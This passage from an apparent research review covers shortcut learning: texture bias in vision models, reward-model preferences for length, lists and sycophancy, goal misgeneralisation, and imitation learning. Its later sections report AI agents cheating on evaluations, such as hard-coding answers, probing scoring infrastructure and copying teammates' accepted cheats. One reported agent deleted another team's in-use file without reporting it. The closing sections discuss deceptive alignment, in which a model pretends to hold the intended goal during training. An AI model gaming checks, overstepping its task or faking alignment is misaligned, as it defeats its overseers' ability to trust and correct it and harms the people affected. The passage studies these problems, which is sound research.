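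In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the test exaggerated the difference. The method that transferred the texture also transferred colours and fragments of outline. It covered the background too, so the texture filled the whole picture and the shape only part of it. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

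Experiments support the objection about the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that networks scored higher on shape when the background texture was removed, although the shapes had not changed. The gain was about as large as the gain on the original test from training networks on pictures with altered textures, a common way to make them use shape. Hermann and colleagues cite a similar experiment, in which networks classified more by shape as the textured background became fainter. The result of a conflict test therefore depends on both what the network learned and how available each cue is in the test pictures.

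Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time in 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy fell. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into tiles and shuffled them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by turning the pictures grey. Twenty people saw the same pictures for a fifth of a second each. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

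| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

They conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. But their alterations removed more of the shape than of the texture. By their own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling 6 × 6 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffling even if it relied on both features equally. Their supplementary tests, which suppressed two features at once, are better evidence. Networks did best when only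 shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

Comparisons between models are safer, because all the models were tested with the same alterations. Modern training raised the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept under local shuffling from 28% to 62% without changing the architecture, so much of the weakness came from the training procedure. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, came closest to the human results. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that part of these gains may come from training on pictures that the developers had altered in similar ways.

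Reliance also varied with the subject matter when Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on several kinds of images. The model depended most on local shape for everyday photographs, but more on colour for medical images and more on texture for satellite images. One would expect this if reliability matters, since fields and residential areas differ more in texture than in outline. Texture may even be the intended feature for satellite images.

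*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image encoders still mostly relied on texture when it conflicted with shape, while encoders trained with language guidance relied markedly more on shape. This agrees with the result for CLIP, although the two tests measure different things.

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, seem to rely on a different proxy, which is a shape's resemblance to familiar objects. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the leading models of the time were much better at recognising shapes of familiar objects than abstract shapes, while people were almost perfect at both. The proxy works for most pictures but not for shapes that don't resemble a familiar object.

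### Coarse features in fabrics and tissue

Some fields rely on the fine detail in pictures. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied pictures of fabrics, ground surfaces, tissue samples and other subjects. They divided each picture into frequency components. Low-frequency components describe gradual changes across the picture, such as shading, and high-frequency ones describe fine detail, such as the threads of a cloth.

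One set of experiments removed components from both the training and test pictures and trained a new network each time. Another left the training pictures unchanged and removed one component at a time from the test pictures, so the fall in accuracy showed how much the trained network relied on that component. Networks relied mainly on a few of the lowest components, yet networks trained without those components were up to 10% more accurate on test pictures from the same source.

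A gain in accuracy from removing a component is better evidence of a shortcut bias than a fall in accuracy under new conditions. The best classifier can always ignore a component that doesn't help, so removing one can never make it more accurate. If a network improves without the component, it had not found the best rule for its own training conditions. Shah and colleagues had seen the same gain in synthetic data, where a network did better after they removed the easiest feature.

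Şirin and colleagues infer that the high-frequency components predicted better than the low ones. But their procedure also made the fine detail easier to use. The low components carry most of the variation in brightness, so rescaling the pictures to a standard spread after removing them amplified the remaining detail. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from losing the proxy and how much from the larger signal.

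The tissue samples are about 77,000 microscope images of colorectal tissue in 14 classes. A ResNet-50 trained on the full images reached 84% accuracy, and one trained without the lowest components reached 88%. Şirin and colleagues describe the low components as background features such as shading or camera effects. In tissue images, these components probably also include some of the overall colour, which can be diagnostic. Burgert and colleagues found that removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of their medical datasets.

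Pretraining on medical images did not reliably solve the problem. Hibou-L and CONCH, both pretrained on tissue images, reached 90% and only 82% accuracy respectively, although each has more than ten times as many parameters as the ResNet-50. CONCH's accuracy also fell sharply without the low components. But the experimenters trained only a final layer for each model, and CONCH's pretraining probably included no images altered in this way, so the unfamiliar input may explain part of the drop.

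Reliance on coarse features also made networks fragile. Artificial fog, which mainly alters the coarse components of an image, cut accuracy by as much as 70%, and training without those components improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. For galaxy and satellite images, removing the coarse components reduced ordinary accuracy by about 1% but raised accuracy on corrupted images by 3–7%. In those images, the coarse features helped under the training conditions, but relying on them left the networks vulnerable when conditions changed.

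### Word overlap and grammar

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. If all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first, the answer is usually yes, and shared words are much easier to detect than grammatical structure. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested this proxy in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) with pairs in which the words match but the first sentence doesn't imply the second, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". After fine-tuning, BERT, a leading language model of the time, did well on the ordinary test but wrongly answered yes to most of these pairs.

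This was puzzling because other researchers had read grammatical structure from BERT's internal activity with high accuracy. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021), Lovering, Jha and colleagues suggested that even when a pretrained model contains a feature, the fine-tuned model may rely on another that is easier to extract, unless the fine-tuning data contain enough evidence against the easier one.

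Lovering and colleagues measured extractability by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a feature from the pretrained model's activity, and calculating the feature's description length from how quickly the probe learned it. Marty and colleagues later did much the same for the coloured digits, but started from networks with random weights. The measure used by Lovering and colleagues is the relevant one for fine-tuning because it shows what is easy for a model after pretraining.

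They then built fine-tuning sets from synthetic strings and from sentences that tested grammatical rules, in which the intended feature determined the label and a proxy often accompanied it. They varied the share of counterexamples, which contained the proxy without the intended feature, and tested the fine-tuned models on cases where only one of the two features was present. Models needed few counterexamples to follow the intended feature when it was easy to extract compared with the proxy, and needed more the harder it was to extract.

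This agrees with the description-length formula, in which pretraining that shortens the description of grammar also reduces the number of exceptions needed. But Lovering and colleagues found a correlation between extractability, evidence and use rather than the formula's exact relationship, and their models were far smaller than current ones.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that language models fine-tuned with rewards instead of labelled examples also tend to rely on features that are easier to extract. This tendency may also occur without any change to a model's weights. The paper cites work by Si and colleagues in which GPT-3 learned a task from examples in its prompt and clearly tended to treat the labels as indicating sentiment rather than topic.

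Larger models with more pretraining generally rely less on proxies. *Think Twice* (2023) measured this in models that answer questions about a text, but found that some larger or more heavily pretrained models relied more on the length of the answer. Flan-T5, which had been trained on many tasks, was close to the human level of bias, while T0, also trained on many tasks, was affected more than models fine-tuned on a single biased dataset. Models trained directly on other question-answering datasets did well on those datasets but still relied on proxies more than people did. Better accuracy on a new dataset therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped using a proxy, since the same proxy may work there too.

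Researchers who want to predict which feature a model will use should measure extractability before fine-tuning, because a proxy can remain easy to extract afterwards if the model needs it. The word "not" doesn't determine on its own whether a film review is favourable, but removing it from "not good" reverses the verdict, so a good model has to represent it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes such features from those that never affect the right answer. In synthetic data, the irrelevant features became harder to extract as their correlation with the label weakened, while features that mattered in combination with others stayed easy to extract. Balancing the training data did not remove these useful features from the model, and should not have, because the model needed them to get the right answer.

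### Length, formatting and agreement in reward models

A reward model gives a score to a response, and developers use these scores to train a language model. They fit the reward model to pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. In the usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>2</sub>)</sup>)

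where s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> are the scores. The intended feature is the quality of the response. Length, formatting and agreement with the user are much easier to detect, and all of them can correlate with quality. A longer answer may be more complete, for instance, and a list may be easier to read.

The people who compare responses can also rely on length and layout, which they can see at a glance, whereas judging two long answers properly requires reading both and checking the facts. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's platform for comparing chatbots, warns that some users may vote without reading both responses carefully or may go by length, tone or formatting. If they do, these features accurately predict the label. A reward model that favours lists because raters did is then fitting the labels correctly, but the labels partly measure formatting instead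 of quality.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured five proxies: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy) and vagueness. They studied four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset and three general-purpose language models used as judges. For each proxy, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the proxy, for example by padding a short answer with redundant phrases. They then had the result rewritten without the exaggeration, so that both versions contained any side effects of rewriting. Three people compared the versions and decided by majority vote.

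A check of 2,500 pairs from the preference data showed how reliable the proxies had been in training. When only one of two responses contained a list, raters had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time.

The rise from 65.5% to 89.5% need not mean that the models exaggerate the raters' preference. The rewritten versions differ as little as possible except in format. If raters choose lists 65.5% of the time, a model that has only the format to judge by should choose the list every time, just as the best rule in the two-cue example always follows the more reliable cue. The size of the score difference would be better evidence of exaggeration. A calibrated model that used only the format would score the response with a list higher by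 ln(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64, and the one with jargon higher by only 0.18. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted how often the difference was positive, so their figures can't show whether the models gave these features too much weight.

People preferred the rewritten lists about as often as the reward models did. But the reward models chose jargon and vagueness much more often than people did, and disagreed with the majority of people on over half of those pairs. In the training data, jargon may have accompanied better answers without being why raters chose them. A reward model that learned this correlation would favour jargon even where it adds nothing. This can't fully explain the preference for vagueness, because Bharadwaj and colleagues single out only lists and jargon as features that raters had favoured in the training sample. The models may have favoured vague answers because such answers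 touch on many points.

On average, a reward model favored the five proxy features, which people slightly disfavored. The features' average correlation was +0.36 with the model's preferences and −0.12 with human preferences on the test pairs.

The results for sycophancy depended on the type of model. Language models acting as judges chose the more flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the pairs. This disagreement doesn't show a bias towards flattery, since two judges choosing at random would disagree on half of the pairs. The human percentages are uncertain by about five points either way, because each proxy had only 100 pairs.

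Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs that contradicted the proxies, to teach the reward model that a padded or jargon-filled response can be the worse one. They took pairs in which neither response showed a given proxy, rewrote the rejected response to exaggerate it, and kept the original verdict. After fine-tuning, the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated versions fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, with almost no change on a general test of reward models. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose by about four points for lists and sycophancy, where the reward models had not started out more biased than people. Contradicting examples are therefore useful only if developers first establish that a model relies too much on the feature.

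### When passing the check is cheaper than the task

Developers also train agents with automatic graders, such as a set of tests that a program has to pass. Passing the tests is a proxy for writing a correct program, and it can take much less work, because an agent that can see the tests could store the expected answers instead of writing a program that handles every input. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists hard-coded answers among the kinds of cheating that others have observed in evaluations, along with searching online for existing solutions and trying to find the scoring functions. AISI defines cheating as reaching the goal by an unintended route, using an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. It does not take cheating to imply an intent to deceive.

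Training can amplify a rare shortcut if the honest method seldom succeeds. Suppose an agent attempts a hard task honestly in 90% of its runs and succeeds in 2% of those. In the other 10%, it tries to cheat and gets past the grader half of the time. Honest successes then make up 1.8% of all runs and successful cheats 5%, so almost three-quarters of the rewarded runs involve cheating. A training method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely will increase cheating faster than honest work. If the grader never detects the cheat, even long training will provide no counterexamples.

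As with reward-seeking, the proxy here predicts reward better than the intended feature does, so the agent's preference for the check may be due to the check's accuracy, its ease of use or both.

Agents differ widely in how often they cheat, according to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios with ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

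In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Deleting one large file is quicker than finding out which files nobody needs, and it satisfies a check that measures only free space.

### What a cheating rate leaves open

Very different patterns of cheating can produce the same average rate. An agent with a rate of 62.8% over 25 scenarios might cheat in about 63% of runs in every scenario, or it might always cheat in about 16 scenarios and almost never in the rest. The first pattern would suggest a general tendency to cheat, and the second would suggest that particular features of a task trigger the behaviour. A rate of 0.8% could come from an agent that cheats in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the others.

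How often models cheat also depends on their instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts. Without an instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. As the prompts became stricter, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Each model's training was the same throughout, so training can't explain the drop. However, four models cheated more under a stricter prompt, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.

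Other agents' behaviour can have an even larger effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models, in which agents shared a record of their submissions. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, compared with 94% after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The weights were again the same, but the evidence about what would count as success had changed.

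These results complicate the inference in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. The inference is reasonable if the agent learned to satisfy whatever check it faces, because that behavior would carry over to those settings. It is weaker if the agent cheated because it misread the limits of the task or took the prompt to permit a shortcut. In the storage example, the agent could have deleted the file because it was trying only to pass the check or because it carelessly assumed the file was unused.

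A low rate of cheating is also ambiguous. A more capable agent may cheat less because it can do more of the tasks honestly with little effort, and it might return to shortcuts on tasks that are hard for it. Developers may also have trained the agent against familiar kinds of cheating, and it could have learned to avoid only those. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses part of this problem by planting exploits in tasks so that a program can detect their use, without relying on human inspectors or language models. The benchmark also tests whether prompts can prevent exploits that they don't mention. Even an exact count of exploits doesn't show why the agent cheated, so researchers also audit models for hidden objectives.

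## Early cues and early-learned features

An agent may be able to use a proxy earlier in an episode than the intended feature, or a model may learn the proxy earlier in training. The evidence on both kinds of timing is limited because in most experiments the earlier feature was also easier, and the experimenters did not vary timing and ease separately.

### How value passes back from a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, which often come only after many actions. To judge actions before a reward arrives, many methods estimate the value of each situation, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward *n* steps away is multiplied by γ<sup>n</sup>. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 counts as 0.77 if 5 steps away and 0.13 if 40 steps away.

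Temporal-difference learning corrects the estimated value V of a situation after a single step, using the reward *r* on that step and the estimated value of the next situation:

ΔV(now) = α × (r + γ × V(next) − V(now))

This is the delta rule again, except that the target includes one of the model's own estimates. Suppose an agent passes through three positions and receives a reward of 1 on leaving the third. With α = 0.5, γ = 0.95 and estimates that start at zero, the values change as follows.

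| Episodes | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| many | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Value spreads backwards from the reward by one position per episode, so the cue nearest the reward gains value first and a cue at the start of the episode gains it last. Cues that appear early in an episode therefore do not gain value earlier in training through this mechanism.

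Many methods speed the process up by also crediting earlier actions directly. The game-playing agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) had a discount factor, γ, of 0.999 and a second parameter, λ, of 0.95. When a reward is larger than expected, the action taken *n* steps earlier receives (γλ)<sup>n</sup> of the credit, which is 0.77 for 5 steps and 0.12 for 40. A discount factor of 0.95 would give almost the same numbers, but γ is part of what the designers ask the agent to maximise, whereas λ affects how fast and how steadily it learns.

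### An earlier reward or an earlier cue

At γ = 0.95, an agent should choose a reward of 1 that is 5 steps away over a reward of 5 that is 40 steps away, because the discounted value of the first is 0.77 and that of the second is 5 × 0.13 = 0.65. An agent that makes this choice is maximizing its objective correctly. If its designers wanted it to wait for the larger reward, they chose the wrong discount factor.

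Discounting alone gives an agent no reason to favour the earlier of two cues for the same reward. Suppose a signpost at the start of a path and a coin at the end both indicate the same reward. At any given moment, that reward is equally far away whichever cue the agent uses. The signpost is worth more only if acting on it brings the reward sooner, or if the reward would otherwise be lost.

When waiting delays the reward, an early cue can be the better one to follow even if it is less reliable. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors, one of which leads to a reward. It has a cue that is right 80% of the time, and can wait *n* steps for one that is right 90% of the time. With a discount factor of γ, waiting is worthwhile if 0.9 × γ<sup>n</sup> is more than 0.8. This allows a wait of up to 2 steps at γ = 0.95, and up to 117 at γ = 0.999. An agent that follows the 80% cue may therefore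 have no shortcut bias at γ = 0.95 but a clear one at γ = 0.999.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, with a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places in test levels, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. This is the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain one way that AI systems can become misaligned.

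The share of coins collected is a misleading measure of the agents' goal, because an agent heading for the end of a level often runs into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a repetition of the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that agents earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible. Langosco and colleagues found that the coin had a slightly larger effect, since their agents missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

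Moving the coin in 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels (2%) greatly reduced the problem, and moving it in more of them reduced it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues found that a small variation in position was enough, since agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also collected coins placed elsewhere.

In the original training levels, running to the right was exactly as reliable as heading for the coin. It was also usable earlier in each level, because the view moves with the agent and shows the coin only near the end. It was probably easier to learn too, since the agent could do it without recognising a coin. The experiment can't separate the effects of these last two advantages.

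The agents' internal estimates suggest that a proxy did not have to appear earlier than the coin to be learned. Each agent had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated the values used to train the actor. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The critic seems to have responded to the wall, which comes into view no earlier than the coin beside it. The actor had learned a different proxy. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The wall, the coin and the position all come just before the reward, yet the actor and critic learned different proxies, so passing value back doesn't determine which feature gets the credit.

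In a maze experiment from the same paper, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. An object's colour and shape come into view together, so timing can't explain the agent's preference for colour.

A preference for early reward also can't explain why the agent in the keys-and-chests environment kept collecting useless keys. Collecting them made the agent open the remaining chests later, which lowered its discounted reward.

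### How many exceptions an agent needs

The 2% figure does not hold in other environments. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find cheese in small mazes and varied the share of training levels that separated the cheese from a proxy. When the proxy was the top left corner, ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The share needed was also about 10% in a version of the keys and chests environment. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough.

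These agents observed the whole maze at every step, so the corner was available no earlier than the dish. The corner was probably easier to learn because it was always in the same place. In the levels without exceptions, going to the corner worked as well as going to the dish, so the tenfold difference suggests that ease of learning alone can greatly affect how much contrary evidence an agent needs.

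Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training can produce an agent that pursues a proxy if the proxy rarely differs from the intended goal. If the reward in each level is at most 1 and only a share α of levels distinguishes the two goals, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly everywhere loses at most α in average reward. Training that can end anywhere within ε of the best possible reward may therefore produce such an agent whenever α is no larger than ε. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a related result for training that is ambiguous between two goals. Both results show that training can produce an agent with the wrong goal, but neither gives the probability, which depends on the network and the training method.

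One remedy is to make the exceptions more common during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that favour levels with high regret, where the agent falls far short of the best possible reward. An agent that runs to an empty corner has high regret on that level, so these methods show it more levels like it. In the corner maze, all of the methods worked when 1% of the original levels were exceptions. The best one, which used exact knowledge of the best possible reward, worked in all three environments with as few as 0.001%. One method that lacked this knowledge did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests because it misjudged where the agent was falling short.

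### Following a partner

Shah, Varma and colleagues give the clearest case of an early cue. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit five coloured spheres in an order that changed with every episode. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present for part of the episode. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left. The experimenters then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and kept losing reward, ending with far less than if it had moved at random.

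The proxy was no more reliable than the intended feature, but it was available earlier and easier to use. The partner's path showed the agent where to go before it entered any sphere, whereas the reward signal came only after each visit. Following the partner also saved the agent from searching through the 120 possible orders for visiting five spheres. The partner was never wrong in training. The designers had also made the partner's position easier to use by adding a training task in which the agent had to predict it.

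Following was thus the best policy in training, so the failure doesn't show a shortcut bias. The agent could observe its own losses and might have stopped following, but no training episode had rewarded it for stopping. The original agent's designers had suggested training with a wider range of partners, which would supply episodes that do.

Another of the paper's experiments varied only the length of the training episodes. In a grid world, agents gained reward for collecting apples and lost it when monsters caught them. Shields destroyed monsters but earned no reward. Monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps, so shields were useful. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes, long after the monsters had gone, and got fewer apples than agents trained on the full length. Agents trained on 100 steps did not have this problem. The 25-step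 episodes ended before collecting shields, the proxy, stopped serving the intended goal. Developers who train agents on short tasks and use them on long ones could produce the same effect.

### Copying the last action

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce an expert's actions from recordings. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate its main hazard with a car that has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, instead of when a pedestrian steps into the road. This works well on the recordings, but on the road the light stays off until the model brakes, so a model that relies on the light never starts braking.

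The light is an effect of braking, so it is a later cue than the pedestrian, but it is easier to detect and can be very reliable. Suppose a driver brakes once in every 200 video frames and holds the brake for 20. A model that repeats the previous action is wrong only on the frame where braking starts and the frame just after it ends, so it is right 99% of the time even though it never begins to brake.

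De Haan and colleagues used the car as an illustration. In their experiments, they added the previous action to the input in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Models given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as models without it, or never did as well. In Pong, the models given the previous action predicted the expert's actions better on held-out recordings but scored lower when they played.

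The paper also reprints results from another group's simulated driving experiment, in which some models could see the car's recent path.

| | With past path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error measure on held-out recordings | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

For an agent, the reliability of a feature can depend on who is acting. In Pong and in the driving test, the proxy was the previous action. It improved predictions on the recordings, so a good classifier should have used it. The previous action in the recordings was the expert's, so it carried information about what the expert had seen. Once the model is in use, the previous action is the model's own and no longer carries that information.

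To find out which inputs matter, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of the inputs. They then tested different subsets in the environment, or asked the expert about situations where different subsets led the network to different actions. This required far fewer questions to the expert than the usual remedy, in which the expert labels the situations the model encounters.

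The problem persists in robotics, and Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call it a standing hazard of imitation learning. They train a small module to correct a large robot-control model, using the difference between a human operator's action and the large model's action as the target. If the module also receives the large model's action as input, it can cancel that action exactly, and it then has to learn the operator's whole behaviour from a handful of corrections. They prove that the best solutions are then the same as if the large model contributed only an input, so they withhold that input. In a socket-insertion task with a real robot, two hours of human data raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%. This compares the corrected model with the uncorrected one, so it doesn't show how much withholding the input helped.

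Guo and colleagues also mention a rival explanation for such failures, covariate shift, in which an imitator's small mistakes take it into situations that the recordings don't cover. This surely happens too, but it can't fully explain the Atari results, because the models with and without the extra symbol learned from otherwise identical recordings.

### Whether the first feature a model learns persists

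Timeliness can also refer to when a network learns a feature during training. Networks tend to learn simple or dominant features first, as the theory of very wide networks predicts. Lim and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture the fastest-learned patterns of a small convolutional network depended on. For Waterbirds, these patterns depended on the background. For CelebA, where the label was blond hair, they depended more on the background and the edges of the face than on the hair.

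A feature's early lead may not last. The lead disappears in a linear model trained for long enough, and in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment a network came to rely less on an easy feature as it learned a more reliable one. Shah, Varma and colleagues describe a similar reversal in an agent that learned continuously, without separate episodes. The agent gained reward by chopping down trees, and new trees grew faster when more trees were left. At first it chopped so poorly that any improvement increased its reward, so it learned to chop as fast as it could. This destroyed nearly all the trees. After a long period with almost no reward, the agent learned to leave the last few standing.

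The recovery was slow because the agent, by pursuing its first goal, had removed the evidence against that goal. The chance of a new tree was about 9% per step with one tree left but only one in a million with none left, so the agent had few opportunities to learn anything. When the experimenters set the one-in-a-million chance to zero, the trees never came back. Later data can displace an agent's early goal, but that goal also affects which data the agent gets.

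*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the most systematic study of training order. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, for example a red cross. Most agents then had a second, equally long stage of training with another object as the goal. Afterwards, each agent chose between the two objects in each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted the preferred one in about 90% of pairs not used to calculate the scores. Shape affected the choices more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem, so neither feature is easier for such agents in general.

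After the second stage, agents still valued features from the first, even if the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more and the new one less. Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values and training raises the goal's value to a fixed target. In a simplified version, all features are equally easy to learn, their values start at zero and the target is 1. Training on a red cross gives red and cross 0.5 each. If the next goal is a black cross, its value is already 0.5, and training splits the remaining 0.5 equally between black and cross.

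| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cross only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

After the second sequence, an agent choosing between a red ring and a black ring will prefer the red one, although its latest training rewarded it for reaching something black. The feature it learned first left less for the new one to explain, much as in gradient starvation. Brown and Young also relate the effect to research on plasticity, a network's capacity to keep learning, which can decline over training. Such a decline would give early experience more influence than later experience, which is called a primacy effect.

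However, the order of the stages accounted for only a small part of the differences between agents. A version of the model that ignored order predicted the choices almost as well. One reason may be that the two goals shared neither colour nor shape in half of the 96 basic two-stage sequences, in which case order makes no difference in the simplified model.

These results also don't show that early values resist contrary evidence. In the basic version of the second stage, the maze contained only the new goal, so the early preference for red persisted because training never penalized it. A stronger test would train one agent on a proxy, then add levels in which the proxy fails, and compare it with an agent that had the same levels mixed in from the start. The experiments with moved coins and cheese used only the mixed version. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, so chance may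 have affected individual cases, and they used only one kind of network.

### Whether a proxy goal comes first

Enough contrary examples will usually correct an early mistake about ordinary features. AI safety researchers worry that this may not hold for goals, because a system could use information about its own training to protect its current goal. Ngo and colleagues describe how this might happen in a model that has acquired a proxy goal. If the model pursues only immediate results, it will act on the proxy, receive low reward whenever the proxy and the intended goal conflict, and change through training until it behaves as intended. If it plans further ahead and can detect that it is in training, it may behave as intended from the start, because high reward protects its goal from change and makes its developers more likely to deploy it. This behavior, called deceptive alignment, would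 allow the model to act on the proxy once training is over.

If a model forms a long-term proxy goal and learns about its training before it adopts the intended goal, the proxy may become permanent. Training examples where the two goals conflict then have no effect, because the model gives the right answer on all of them.

One counterargument is that this order is unlikely for language models. Pretraining already gives them concepts such as following instructions or behaving ethically, so goal training only has to connect one of these to the model's choices. The concept may be flawed, but a model that can't distinguish its own version from the intended one has no reason to pretend to have the intended goal. Whenever the flaw reduces reward, training can correct the concept. To replace it with a deceptive strategy, the model would need a second, better concept of the intended goal alongside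 the first, and a small step towards that wouldn't immediately increase reward.

One objection from critics is that a model that understands the raters' systematic errors might adopt the goal of getting high ratings. Defenders of the argument reply that this is a different failure from deceptive alignment. They are right, but the distinction offers little reassurance, since such a model might also lie to its raters.

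A second difficulty is how accurate the early concept has to be. If it must be very accurate, most early concepts are really proxies, and the original worry returns. The reply is that accuracy matters less than whether the goal is tied to the model's best available concept of what training rewards, since such a goal would improve as the model's understanding grew. But this assumes that the goal keeps following the improving concept. The model might instead keep its first, crude version as a fixed goal and form the better concept separately, which would give it a reason to protect the crude goal.

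The argument is strongest against arbitrary goals that have little to do with the task, because training would remove them early, before the model could plan to keep them. It is weaker against proxies that closely track the intended goal, as most of the proxies in these experiments did. BERT also relied on shared words even though it already represented grammar, which counts against the assumption that a model that has a concept will use it. But models need fewer counterexamples when the intended feature is easy to extract, which partly supports the argument.

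The maze experiments can't show which side is right, because their agents start from random weights, with no concept of the intended goal for training to connect to, and can't tell from the maze that they are in training.

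## Conditioning experiments: intensity, reliability and delay

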